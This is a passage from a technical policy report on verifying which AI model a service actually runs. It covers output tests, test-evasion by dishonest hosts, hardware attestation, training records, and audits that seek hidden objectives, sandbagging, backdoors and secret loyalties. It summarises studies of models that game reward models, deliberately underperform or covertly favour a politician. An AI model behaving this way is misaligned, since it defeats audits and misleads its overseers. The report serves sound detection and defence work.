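**Fixed version names** such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 identify the release customers are paying for and prevent a developer from openly replacing it under the same name. They are easy to provide, and every contract should require them. But a name identifies the intended model, not the software or servers behind it, and the customers who were misrouted in August 2025 had all requested the correct model.

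**Change notices** can cover prompts, settings and precision as well as weights, if the contract requires it. A company can only report changes it knows about. Under the US rule described earlier, the seven-day period would have started only once Anthropic had identified the problem.

**Reference outputs** are the closest substitute for the missing public copy. When a developer releases a closed model, an auditor could choose prompts in secret, watch the developer run the model on them in a controlled set-up, and store the answers. The auditor could later put the same prompts to the live service and measure the distance between the new answers and the stored ones. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* already offers something similar for Kimi by including Moonshot's official responses in its dataset. Monthly tests for two years, each using 25 new prompts with ten answers per prompt, would require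 the auditor to store 600 prompts and 6,000 answers. This is a small burden for a large developer, and it doesn't reveal the weights.

The auditor needs to be present when the developer produces the answers, or the developer could use a better model than the one it sells. The auditor should also record the settings and system prompt, and collect a new set of answers after each announced change.

An official service, where one exists, can serve as the reference. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller's answers with the official API's on facts so obscure that models differ in whether they get them right. In trials, the method detected all 155 substitutions and flagged none of 16 genuine services. It works for closed models, but it can't detect a fault in the official service itself.

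**Repeated tests** can detect a change without a reference by comparing a service's current behavior with its past behavior. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts on which a model is almost equally likely to begin with either of two tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can alter which token it favors. They tried the method on 131 endpoints from 34 providers, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only the output. Services that reveal token probabilities are even easier to monitor. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes detecting a single step of fine-tuning from a one-token prompt and a one-token reply. Neither method would help if the host had run the wrong model from the start.

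Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a monthly test wrongly flags an honest service 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Each test would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.4% to keep the yearly chance at 5%. A single failed test should therefore lead to a second test with new prompts, then to questions for the host, and only after that to penalties.

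A sensible contract for a closed model would combine version names and notices, which cover planned changes, with stored answers and repeated tests, which help catch unplanned ones. It should also require the developer to keep its routing and deployment records long enough to investigate a failed test.

### When the host recognises the test

A dishonest host could run the genuine model only for the auditor. Many tests make this easy because they are recognizable. The auditor may send the same prompt ten times in a row, ask for hundreds of random digits or use a published list of questions. The host needs only a filter that detects such requests and sends them to the genuine model.

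*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to avoid such patterns. The auditor sends each prompt to the service only once and chooses prompts that resemble ordinary users' questions. A local copy of the model answers each prompt many times, and the auditor checks where the service's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly from lowest to highest. The test needs the model's weights, so for a closed model the auditor would have to use stored answers.

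Auditors should also randomise the time, account and region of their tests. Suppose a host diverts 10% of ordinary requests to a cheaper model. If the auditor's 200 requests look ordinary, about 20 will go to the cheaper model. If the host recognises 90% of them as tests and doesn't divert those, only about two will, and the audit will probably pass. Disguising the requests can therefore matter more than sending more of them. A government agency has an advantage because it can mix test prompts into its own staff's traffic.

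Randomisation doesn't help against a substitute that imitates the real model well enough. Zhang, Zhang and Qin cite research in which a weaker model, after fine-tuning, passed as a stronger one in fingerprint tests. Very rare substitution is also hard to detect. In their own trials, detecting a substitute took about 32 queries when it answered 10% of requests and 64 when it answered 5%. If that pattern held, detection at 1% would take about 320 queries, and for closely related models the number rises much faster as substitution becomes rarer. If a host changed the model only for requests that mentioned a particular company, a random sample might never include one. To verify every answer, a customer would need evidence from the machine that produced it.

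## Verifying closed weights with attested hardware

Many recent server processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of the machine that encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read or change it. The processor also hashes the program as it loads and signs the hash, called a measurement, with a key tied to the chip. In remote attestation, another computer checks the signed measurement before relying on the program. For a closed model, this could show which weights a service is running without disclosing them.

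### One release of weights

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI inside TEEs, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard for closed weights that leave their developer's own servers. Developers increasingly face customers who insist on running models on infrastructure the customers control (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). OPAQUE's Imran Siddique told Pogorelec that "WCM protects the model from the customer".

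Suppose a lab agrees to let a ministry run its closed model on the ministry's machines. Siddique describes how the release would work in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and writes a manifest that identifies them and lists the measurements of the serving programs allowed to open them. The lab and a custodian, who operates the key service, both sign it.
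2. The ministry's server starts a serving program in a TEE and asks the key service for the decryption key.
3. The key service replies with a random challenge that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing the program's measurement, the challenge and a public key that the program has just created. If the manifest requires a GPU, the GPU supplies signed evidence as well.
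5. The key service checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, makes sure that nobody has revoked them, and looks for the measurement on the manifest's list.
6. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the model's key so that only this program can open it. The program then decrypts the weights.

If an engineer at the ministry changed the approved program to copy out the weights, the program's measurement would no longer match the manifest, and the key service would not release the key.

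The program must also renew its permission at set intervals, or else stop serving and wipe the key. This gives the lab a lot of power over the ministry. A security patch to the serving program changes its measurement, and the lab must approve the new one. The lab could also stop the model by declining to renew the permission. A ministry that wants to run the model itself to be independent of the lab should settle in the contract when the lab may decline.

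### What OPAQUE demonstrated

OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and on separate AMD and Intel servers hosted by Azure and Google Cloud. According to Pogorelec, the public demonstration instead runs the key service and the serving program together in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence in place of a report from a real chip and a placeholder in place of a real key.

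Siddique ran this demonstration with an approved measurement and then with a different one. The software released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and withheld it for the other. The demonstration didn't load any weights. The software also passed all 91 checks in the accompanying test suite, but these use synthetic processor certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. The results therefore show that the software responds correctly to a given report, but not that a real chip would protect the weights.

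Siddique writes that the format needs independent implementations, but nobody appears to have published one as of early December 2026. OPAQUE found that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files, but both builds came from the same code. A second team working only from the specification would be more likely to find ambiguities in it. Until an independent implementation exists, a buyer could reasonably ask for a trial on the machines it plans to use, but shouldn't make WCM compulsory.

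### Showing a customer which weights are running

The same kind of report can protect the customer. Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, sketches how this could work for a language model with secret weights and an open-source serving program:

- The customer, or an expert the customer trusts, reads the serving program's code and works out what its measurement should be.
- The host starts the program in a TEE. The program loads the weights, hashes them and includes the hash in the processor's signed report.
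- The customer checks the signature and the program's measurement. If both are right, the customer can believe the hash of the weights, because trustworthy code computed it.
- The customer compares that hash with the one in the contract.

The program has to hash the copy in protected memory, because the host could swap a file on an ordinary disk between the check and the loading. According to *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, hashing 100 gigabytes on a CPU can take several minutes, but the program needs to do this only when it loads the model.

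The customer's encrypted connection must also end inside the TEE and use a key that appears in the signed report. Otherwise, a dishonest host could show the customer a genuine report from one machine and answer from another. With this link in place, the host gains nothing by recognising test questions, a tactic that seriously weakens tests based only on outputs.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has offered a service of this general kind since 16 September 2026. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that every answer comes with an attestation report on the hardware, software and security policies, at no extra charge. Cohere plans to publish the serving code so that auditors can check that it doesn't leak data. Kerner found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. A buyer should ask about this and whether the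 report includes a hash of the weights.

Other parts of an AI service are worth measuring besides the weights. Microsoft's confidential inference service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Including the system prompt would expose unauthorised changes by an employee that a hash of the weights would miss.

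Attestation can't show that approved software works properly. It would presumably have missed the compiler bug that affected Claude in 2025, because Anthropic was running the software it intended to run. Siddique similarly points out that if an approved program contains a function that exports the weights, attestation won't remove it.

### Who vouches for the hash

Imamura observes that when a program is secret, a matching measurement proves only that "something with this digest is running". The same is true of weights. If the developer supplies both the hash and the service, a match shows that the developer is consistent, but not that these are the weights a safety institute evaluated.

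The evaluator therefore has to vouch for the hash. It could compute the hash from the copy it tested, then sign a statement that lists the hash, the tests and the results. An evaluator with only API access would need either access to the weights or a TEE that hashes the weights and runs the tests on them.

Imamura proposes the second option, in which an openly published auditing program runs in a TEE and produces a signed result tied to the hash. The prototype checks Python code for security problems, so its use on language models is still an idea. Imamura also warns that a developer could run many audits and show only the favourable ones. A buyer can prevent this by choosing the tests and settings in advance.

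### Private Cloud Compute and an attested audit

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for the user's device. It originally ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's facilities, but Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* describes its expansion to Google Cloud. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, June 2026) reports that the new Siri uses a custom version of Google's Gemini model and runs on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs.

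Apple has opened much of the system to inspection. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the binaries that run on its servers and to give researchers access to live machines in a research mode. Its 2024 commitments, which a user reproduced on ComputerBase, include a public, append-only log of the measurements of all code. Apple also provides a security guide and a virtual research lab, according to SecurityWeek's *Apple Opens Private Cloud Compute for Public Security Inspection*. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections on Google Cloud over the summer of 2026.

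Apple makes the devices that check the software and also decides which software they accept. The public log lets researchers inspect what Apple has approved, but users still rely on Apple's device to reject anything else. The system is mainly meant to protect users' data. Apple's 2024 list of what it publishes covers the operating system, applications and other executables but doesn't mention weights, so the system may not help someone check whether an evaluator tested the model behind Siri.

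*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Cambridge, describes a research design that lets a developer and an auditor test a model without showing each other their files. Each first checks the attestation of a trusted execution environment (TEE), then sends encrypted files that only the TEE can open. The developer sends the weights, and the auditor sends the test program and questions. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed result that ties the score to hashes of the weights, program and questions. When a user later asks the model a question in another TEE, the answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the same weights and score.

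| | Private Cloud Compute | Attestable Audits |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | In use | Research prototype |
| What becomes public | Binaries, code measurements and research tools | The TEE's software, hashes of the model and tests, and the score |
| What stays secret | Users' requests | Weights, test program, test questions and users' prompts |
| Measured cost | Apple doesn't appear to have published a figure | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU |

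Keeping the test questions secret stops the developer from training the model to pass them. The auditor never gets a copy of the weights, which removes the usual commercial objection to a thorough test.

The design also includes an optional step in which a TEE quantises the model and signs a statement linking the original's hash to the quantised copy's hash. Someone who made a GGUF file from an open-weight model this way could also prove which weights it came from, so customers wouldn't have to repeat the conversion to check.

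### The cost of protection

Schnabl and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. The model produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but that figure compares an unprotected CPU with a GPU. The prices in the paper imply about 48 times for the enclave.

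Most of that slowdown came from the lack of a GPU, and newer hardware has largely removed it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, compared the same machine with protection on and off. A well-configured model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells this kind of service, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also cites low losses of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost nothing for one with 70 billion.

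Standard serving software can lose 30–40% of its performance because the processor must encrypt each instruction it sends to the GPU, which adds about 12 microseconds per instruction. In a simulated step of text generation with about 181 instructions, this protection increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software sent all the instructions as one package, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. A small host can therefore avoid most of the slowdown, but it needs staff who know how to package the instructions or software that already does.

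These figures exclude the time for attestation and for starting the protected machine. Asad and Grunseid's results contradict *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), which still described TEEs as unable to handle several GPUs, but they cover only a single server, and the largest models may need several. At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion weights would take up 1.4 terabytes. The eight GPUs in the test have just under 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, which would leave very little for users' conversations.

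### Whom the customer still has to trust

The chip maker controls the keys that make a report believable. If it vouched for a fake chip, by mistake or under pressure from a government, customers would accept false reports. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on several makers' hardware so that each party can choose which result to trust, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the weights.

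Firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, can have security flaws. When makers fix one, they can revoke the old version so that its reports no longer pass verification. Imamura points out that audit certificates issued on the old version would then fail too, and someone would have to rerun the audits. A contract should specify who pays for the repeat audits and how quickly the host must install updates.

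**The verifier** decides which measurements are acceptable and whether a report matches them. When a protected machine in Cohere's service starts, Intel can check it against values registered with Intel. Intel also makes some of the processors, so a customer who relies on this check may be trusting Intel for both the hardware and its verification. Cohere says customers can also check reports themselves with open-source tools, which would reduce that dependence.

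**Physical custody** is currently the weakest point. Imamura cites research in which attackers with access to the machine could extract signing keys from current TEEs using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can forge attestation reports. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* explains that makers have accepted weaker physical protection in return for speed. Makers can revoke a key they know was stolen, but, as Pogorelec notes, you can't tell from a valid signature that the key was stolen.

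This is especially awkward for WCM, because the customer who has the machine is the one the lab wants to keep away from the weights. With a closed service, a developer that runs its model in its own building controls the machine used to check its honesty. Imamura recommends a host with no reason to cheat, such as a cloud company with tightly guarded data centres. A cloud company that invests in the developer or sells a competing model may not be neutral enough.

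Outside inspection of the premises and procedures can help. Apple (2026) has published an Ernst & Young report on the controls over Private Cloud Compute's provisioning system from May 2025 to April 2026. That period ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud, so the new sites need their own evidence.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the chip. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to its weights. When the model answers a question, the developer's software expresses the calculation as a large set of equations and produces a proof that the committed weights gave that answer. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights. Stealing a key from a server does not help an attacker forge a proof.

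The difficulty is the amount of computation these proofs require. In 2024 Sun, Li and Zhang's zkLLM could prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. If that time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 would take nearly eight hours. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported about 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on one processor core. Newer systems may well be faster, but in October 2026 Imamura still judged general-purpose proofs impractical for heavy workloads such as a GPU-based audit.

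Proving only a sample of answers would be more realistic. The developer would record a commitment to every question and answer, and an auditor would later choose some at random and demand proofs. If the developer had used a cheaper model for 10% of answers, a random sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving 30 answers at 15 minutes each would take seven and a half hours of computing. The developer couldn't use the correct model only for the tested answers, because the auditor would choose them after the model had answered. However, the service would have to use exactly the same arithmetic as the proof system, which could make ordinary answers slower.

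A proof has the same limitation as a hash in a hardware report. It ties the answer to the committed weights, but an evaluator must still confirm that those are the weights it tested.

### Would a hardware requirement favour closed providers?

A government requirement for attested hardware in every AI system would favour large providers, which already buy the newest servers and employ people who can configure them. A clinic that runs Olmicro on an old desktop computer would not meet the requirement, even though it has better evidence about its model than almost any customer of a closed service. It can hash the weights itself, read the serving code and inspect the training data.

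The clinic doesn't need attestation to learn what its own computer is running, unless it suspects that an intruder or an employee has tampered with it. Attestation is most useful when somebody else runs the model and the customer can't inspect the machine. A fair rule would require attestation for hosted services used for sensitive work, and let organisations that run their own models rely on file signatures, hashes and ordinary security checks.

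Hosted models are easier to verify when their weights are open. If a host runs Kimi in a TEE, a customer can download the published files, calculate their hash and compare it with the one in the signed report, without relying on the developer or an auditor. The host doesn't have to be a large company. Confidential AI, which sells confidential computing, lists Kimi K3 among its products, and smaller hosts can rent protected machines from the big cloud companies.

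Small hosts would still have to pay to adapt their software, and some would have to replace GPUs that can't produce attestation reports. A government could reduce that burden by funding a tested open-source serving program with published measurements. It could also phase in the rule as hosts replace their hardware, and accept output tests and audits of their records until then.

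## Checking training history and looking for planted behaviour

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Attested hardware could have shown the teams which weights they were testing, but not what training had done to those weights.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes an experiment with a language model that exploited quirks in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. A language model that learns these quirks can get high scores without giving better answers. The model in the experiment, for instance, added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong, and it hid what it was doing. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model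 Organism* and have published a replica.

The three teams with access to the weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find it. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, most outside auditors are also limited to sending questions.

The training data helped because it included documents about the quirks, so a search could turn up an explanation that the model's answers would not reveal. The weights helped because they let researchers break the model's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that sometimes correspond to a recognisable idea. In the replica, one feature became active when the model recommended films nobody had asked about, wrote needless decimal places or urged people to vote. Someone who saw only the answers might have thought these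 behaviours were unrelated.

Four teams are too few to give a detection rate. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team limited to questioning the model. The result also doesn't show how much the weights and the data each helped, because the successful teams had both. It does show that skilled people can find a concealed objective with enough access.

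People who have played the auditing game can't replay it because they know the answer, so in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic researchers had AI agents play it many times. A single agent won 13% of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

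### Newer audits

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models, averaging 51.3% across all the tools on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest.

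The best tool in AuditBench had a second model write many varied passages for the target model to continue. Tools that examined the target's internals did worse, which seems to conflict with the results of the 2025 game. But the AuditBench agent had no training data to search, and it often failed to make good use of the evidence its tools produced. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. Customers of a closed chat service often can't make the model continue raw text, so they may need the developer's permission even for this method, which doesn't examine the model's internals.

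Auditors with access to the weights still misclassified most of the models in a game run by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team was given five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The team could examine the models' internals but did not know how they had been trained. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one model correctly, missing one of the underperforming models and wrongly accusing all three honest ones. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further, it classified two correctly, fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin.

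The test was harsh because the opposing team had given the honest models odd habits to make them look suspicious. Taylor and colleagues also say that one team and ten models, including those from a practice game, are too few for statistical guarantees. Still, these audits can wrongly accuse honest models, so an agency that cancelled a contract after a single audit could easily punish an honest supplier. The supplier should be able to see the evidence and have a second team examine it.

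### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish three kinds of planted behaviour:

- **Systematic bias:** The model favours a viewpoint across many answers. Evaluators can find this by asking about political subjects repeatedly, though people disagree about what counts as neutral.
- **Backdoor:** The model misbehaves only when a particular trigger appears, so tests without the trigger find nothing.
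- **Secret loyalty:** The model works for a particular person or organisation in many different situations, without needing a fixed trigger.

They consider secret loyalty the most serious long-term threat. When they wrote, they thought models lacked the awareness and independence needed for its most sophisticated form, but might soon acquire them.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, studied a limited form of secret loyalty, in which models favoured one politician in certain conversations and otherwise behaved normally. None of the five questioning methods they tried ever exposed the loyalty when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When the auditor knew which politician it was, the most successful combination of method and model exposed the loyalty in 17%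 of answers.

Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate random samples of the training conversations for anything concerning. It flagged poisoned examples even when they were only about 3% of the data, although a larger share of its warnings were then false. Someone with only a closed model's outputs or an open-weight model's files could not have made this check.

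None of the three behaviours would invalidate a signature, because the developer signs the weights after training. Once researchers had found the problem, the signature would still help customers work out whether they had the affected file.

### The AI integrity report and models made by others

Banerjee and Aarne wrote *AI Integrity* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. They treat poisoned training data as the main danger, whether an attacker puts it on the public web or an insider adds it to a private dataset. They also worry that someone could replace the finished weights with a poisoned version, which signed checkpoints would help prevent.

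They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers, followed by insiders and terrorist groups. The insiders include chief executives, who can often override security controls. A future AI system might also tamper with the training of its successor. They rank ordinary criminals low because theft and ransomware pay better.

Banerjee and Aarne make four recommendations to the US government:

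- **Test attacks:** Intelligence agencies would try to break into developers' systems, while specialist companies tried to poison models on isolated test machines. One or two volunteer companies would go first. By the third year, participation could become compulsory for frontier developers with large federal contracts.
- **Voluntary standards:** The standards agency NIST would set three levels of protection. The lowest would address groups of about ten people with up to $1 million, and the highest would address state operations with 1,000 people and nearly $1 billion.
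- **Information sharing:** Developers, data centre operators and security agencies would exchange warnings, with legal protection for companies that discuss attacks on their models.
- **Research:** Government research agencies would fund work on detecting planted behaviour, securing infrastructure and controlling models that may be compromised.

These proposals fit American closed developers well, but most of them need a developer that cooperates with the US government, so they do little for an agency that downloads Kimi. The named members of the information-sharing centre are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The report also covers only frontier systems, those that match the most capable models of their time, so it excludes most open-weight models. Yet its main example of a real attack is DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model.

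Open-weight models need at least as much attention because, as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone in their long supply chains could introduce a backdoor. An agency should therefore audit the copy it will run rather than rely on someone else's audit of the original.

One approach in *AI Integrity*, called AI control, works for models made by others. The agency would assume the model may be compromised, so it would monitor what the model does, limit what it can reach and run it in an isolated environment. Anyone hosting an open-weight model can do this without asking the developer. An agency could also buy models from several developers and have one model check another's work, though this helps less if the models were trained on the same poisoned web pages.

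### What outsiders can do with Olmo's training data

Ai2's Olmo 3 has up to 32 billion parameters, many more than the newer Olmicro models, so it better shows what publishing the data achieves for a model that an agency might use. Its main corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, contains 6.35 trillion tokens according to *SwaFlow* (2026), whose researchers reused it to train their own models. About 4.8 trillion come from web pages, 0.8 trillion from scientific PDFs and 0.5 trillion from code. The rest is mathematics, research papers and Wikipedia.

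After the main training, Olmo 3 went through a second stage on 100 billion tokens. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2 drew these from a new pool of 2.19 trillion tokens and used a new method to keep test questions out. Ai2 lists each source with its number of tokens and documents. Anyone can download the data and search it for a particular website, phrase or test question. This allows far more checking than a public training summary under EU law does.

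Outsiders can also use Ai2's OlmoTrace tool to find passages in the training data that match phrases in a model's answer word for word. A match shows where the model could have seen a phrase, but not that the passage caused the answer. The tool can also miss a source that the model has paraphrased.

Retraining the model costs much more than searching its data. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives this for a 32-billion-parameter model and 6 trillion tokens:

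- **Computation:** 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.
- **Time:** about 800,000 GPU-hours, if each GPU manages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.
- **Cost:** about $1.6 million at $2 per GPU-hour, before staff, storage, failed runs and the later training stages.

The same estimate for a 7-billion-parameter model is about $350,000. A government could afford either, but most universities could not. Universities could instead start from one of Ai2's intermediate checkpoints and retrain a short stretch. Retraining a thousandth of the larger run would cost about $1,600.

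Even then, the new weights would probably not match Ai2's exactly, because rounding differences build up over a long run. Instructions can also be unclear. Dolma 3 Mix marks some web text for removal as duplicate, but *SwaFlow* found no statement of how to apply the marks and left the text in. The marks affect 14.3% of the documents but only 1.63% of the text. *SwaFlow*'s comparisons didn't depend on an exact match, but an auditor trying to reproduce Olmo 3 would have needed to ask Ai2. Publishing a hash of the final, processed data would at least let outsiders check whether they had prepared it correctly.

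### Signing records while the model trains

A developer that won't publish its data can still have someone else record what goes into the training run. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype of a platform that does this. The platform runs the training itself, so it doesn't have to believe the developer's account:

1. The developer uploads the dataset, the starting model and the settings.
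2. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, using a program that the developer can't change.
3. The platform records the settings, software and results, and hashes every input and output file.
4. It signs these records and produces a signed bill of materials in the CycloneDX format.
5. A customer with the platform's public key can check the signatures and compare the hashes with the files.

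This addresses the main weakness of a bill of materials written by the developer, because the developer can't leave out a dataset that the platform has fed to the model. The extra work took about 0.4 seconds per job, however long the training lasted, which was less than 0.2% of the running time for a job of nearly four minutes.

The prototype works only with approved programs for fairly simple tasks, such as classifying images, and can't train a large language model. Frontier developers constantly write new training code, which the platform would have to approve first. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge this loss of flexibility and suggest that trusted execution environments could later allow more custom code. They also acknowledge that the platform won't detect poisoned data in a valid format, so it would train on the data, hash it correctly and sign the result.

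A platform like this would suit a small firm that fine-tunes Kimi, because fine-tuning uses a few standard programs and takes much less computing power than training a model from scratch. If a public body ran the platform, the firm could give a ministry an independent record of the fine-tuning, though not of Moonshot's original training.

### Proving that a run used the stated data

A developer might prefer to train on its own machines and prove afterwards what it did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a training transcript, which contains the settings, the data in order and snapshots of the weights. A checker could repeat parts of the run and compare the results with the snapshots, but developers would probably refuse to hand over the full transcript.

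Proof-of-Learning, an early method in which a checker repeats selected parts of the training log, can be forged. *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work in which researchers made false logs that passed the check and cost less than honest training. Another early method, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), uses the fact that a model temporarily does better on text it has just seen. This can support a claim that a document was in the training data, but it is poor at revealing extra documents that the developer didn't declare.

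Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, describe a method that covers undeclared data too. It works like this:

1. The checker receives the starting weights, and the developer commits to the program that will update them.
2. At every training step, recording software hashes the batch of data and takes short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update.
3. The software adds these to a signed chain in which each record depends on the previous one.
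4. For a random sample of steps, the software repeats the update and checks that it gets the recorded result.
5. Afterwards, the checker confirms that the chain is unbroken, that the repeated steps matched and that the released weights fit a fingerprint in the chain.
6. The checker can then ask whether a particular text was in the training data.

Suppose a toy model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number in the data. If the data are 4, 6 and 2, the weight goes from 0 to 2, then to 4, then to 3. If the developer secretly used 10 in place of 6 but still declared 6, the recorded weight after the second step would be 6, but repeating that step with the declared data would give 4. If the developer instead inserted an undeclared step between two declared ones, the weight at the end of one record would differ from the weight at the start of the next.

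A real model has too many weights to store at every step, so the fingerprint combines them into a much smaller set of numbers, chosen so that altering only a few weights always changes the fingerprint. An altered model could in principle have the same fingerprint, but when Liu and Sharma searched for one that also behaved differently, their checks caught every attempt.

If the software repeats 1% of steps, the chance of catching at least one of k dishonest updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. This is 63% for 100 updates and 95% for 300, but only 1% for a single update. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in amounts large enough to poison a model, but they spread that data evenly through the run. For sensitive models, a buyer should ask for a much larger share of steps to be repeated.

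The method made training up to 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory on a model with 2 billion parameters. A 19% increase would add about $300,000 to the cost of a $1.6 million run. Checking the chain afterwards needs only an ordinary processor. Zero-knowledge proofs wouldn't require the repeated steps, but they are much slower. One system that Liu and Sharma cite takes up to a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. If the time grew in proportion, a 2-billion-parameter model could take more than three minutes per update, and a training run has many thousands of updates.

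The recording software is the weakest part of the design. It runs on the developer's own machine, and the practical version assumes that the developer can't alter or imitate a deliberately scrambled program inside it. A determined company with good engineers might be able to do so. Running the recorder in a trusted execution environment would give stronger protection, but the checker would have to trust the chip maker. Nobody has shown that the method works on a model close to the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 1,400 times as many parameters as the largest model in the tests.

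Like AIBoMGen's signature, a valid proof would also say nothing about whether the declared data were safe.

### Who can make each check

| Check | Closed model | Open-weight model | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question the model | Any customer, within the service's limits | Anyone with enough hardware, or through a host | Anyone with enough hardware, or through a host |
| Examine its internals | Developer and auditors it admits | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone with enough hardware |
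| Search the training data | Developer and auditors it admits | Developer and auditors it admits | Anyone |
| Repeat part of the training | Developer and auditors it admits | Developer and auditors it admits | Anyone who can pay for the computing |
| Match a signed training record to the model | Auditor with the weights | Anyone, if the developer publishes the record | Anyone, if the developer publishes the record |
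| Check a training witness | Auditor with the weights | Anyone, to see whether the run used a text they hold | Anyone, for that and for the full declared data |

The last two checks work only if the developer prepared for them before training began. A buyer can't add them to a finished model, so a rule requiring them could apply only to new models.

### Confidential access or public release

Publishing the training data lets people search it without the developer's permission, but they may still miss poisoned text. Olmo 3's second training stage used 236 million documents. If 250 of them were poisoned, a person reading documents at random would have to read about 2.8 million to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

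A language model can read the training data, so the harder problem is recognising the poisoned documents. At 10 cents per million tokens, reading all 100 billion tokens would cost $10,000. If the model found all 250 poisoned documents but wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand, it would produce about 236,000 false warnings, and only about one warning in 945 would be real. Banerjee and Aarne argue that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let through enough poisoned text to compromise a model trained on trillions of tokens. They also cite an experiment in which a language model failed to filter out disguised poisoned text, even though researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked.

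Public training data is much more useful when investigators know what they are looking for. After a warning about a particular code repository, anyone could check whether Olmo 3's data contained it, but for Kimi or Claude the public would have to wait for Moonshot or Anthropic to answer. Publishing the data also lets an attacker study which kinds of text passed the developer's filters, but for a model of Olmo 3's size, easier investigation is probably worth that risk.

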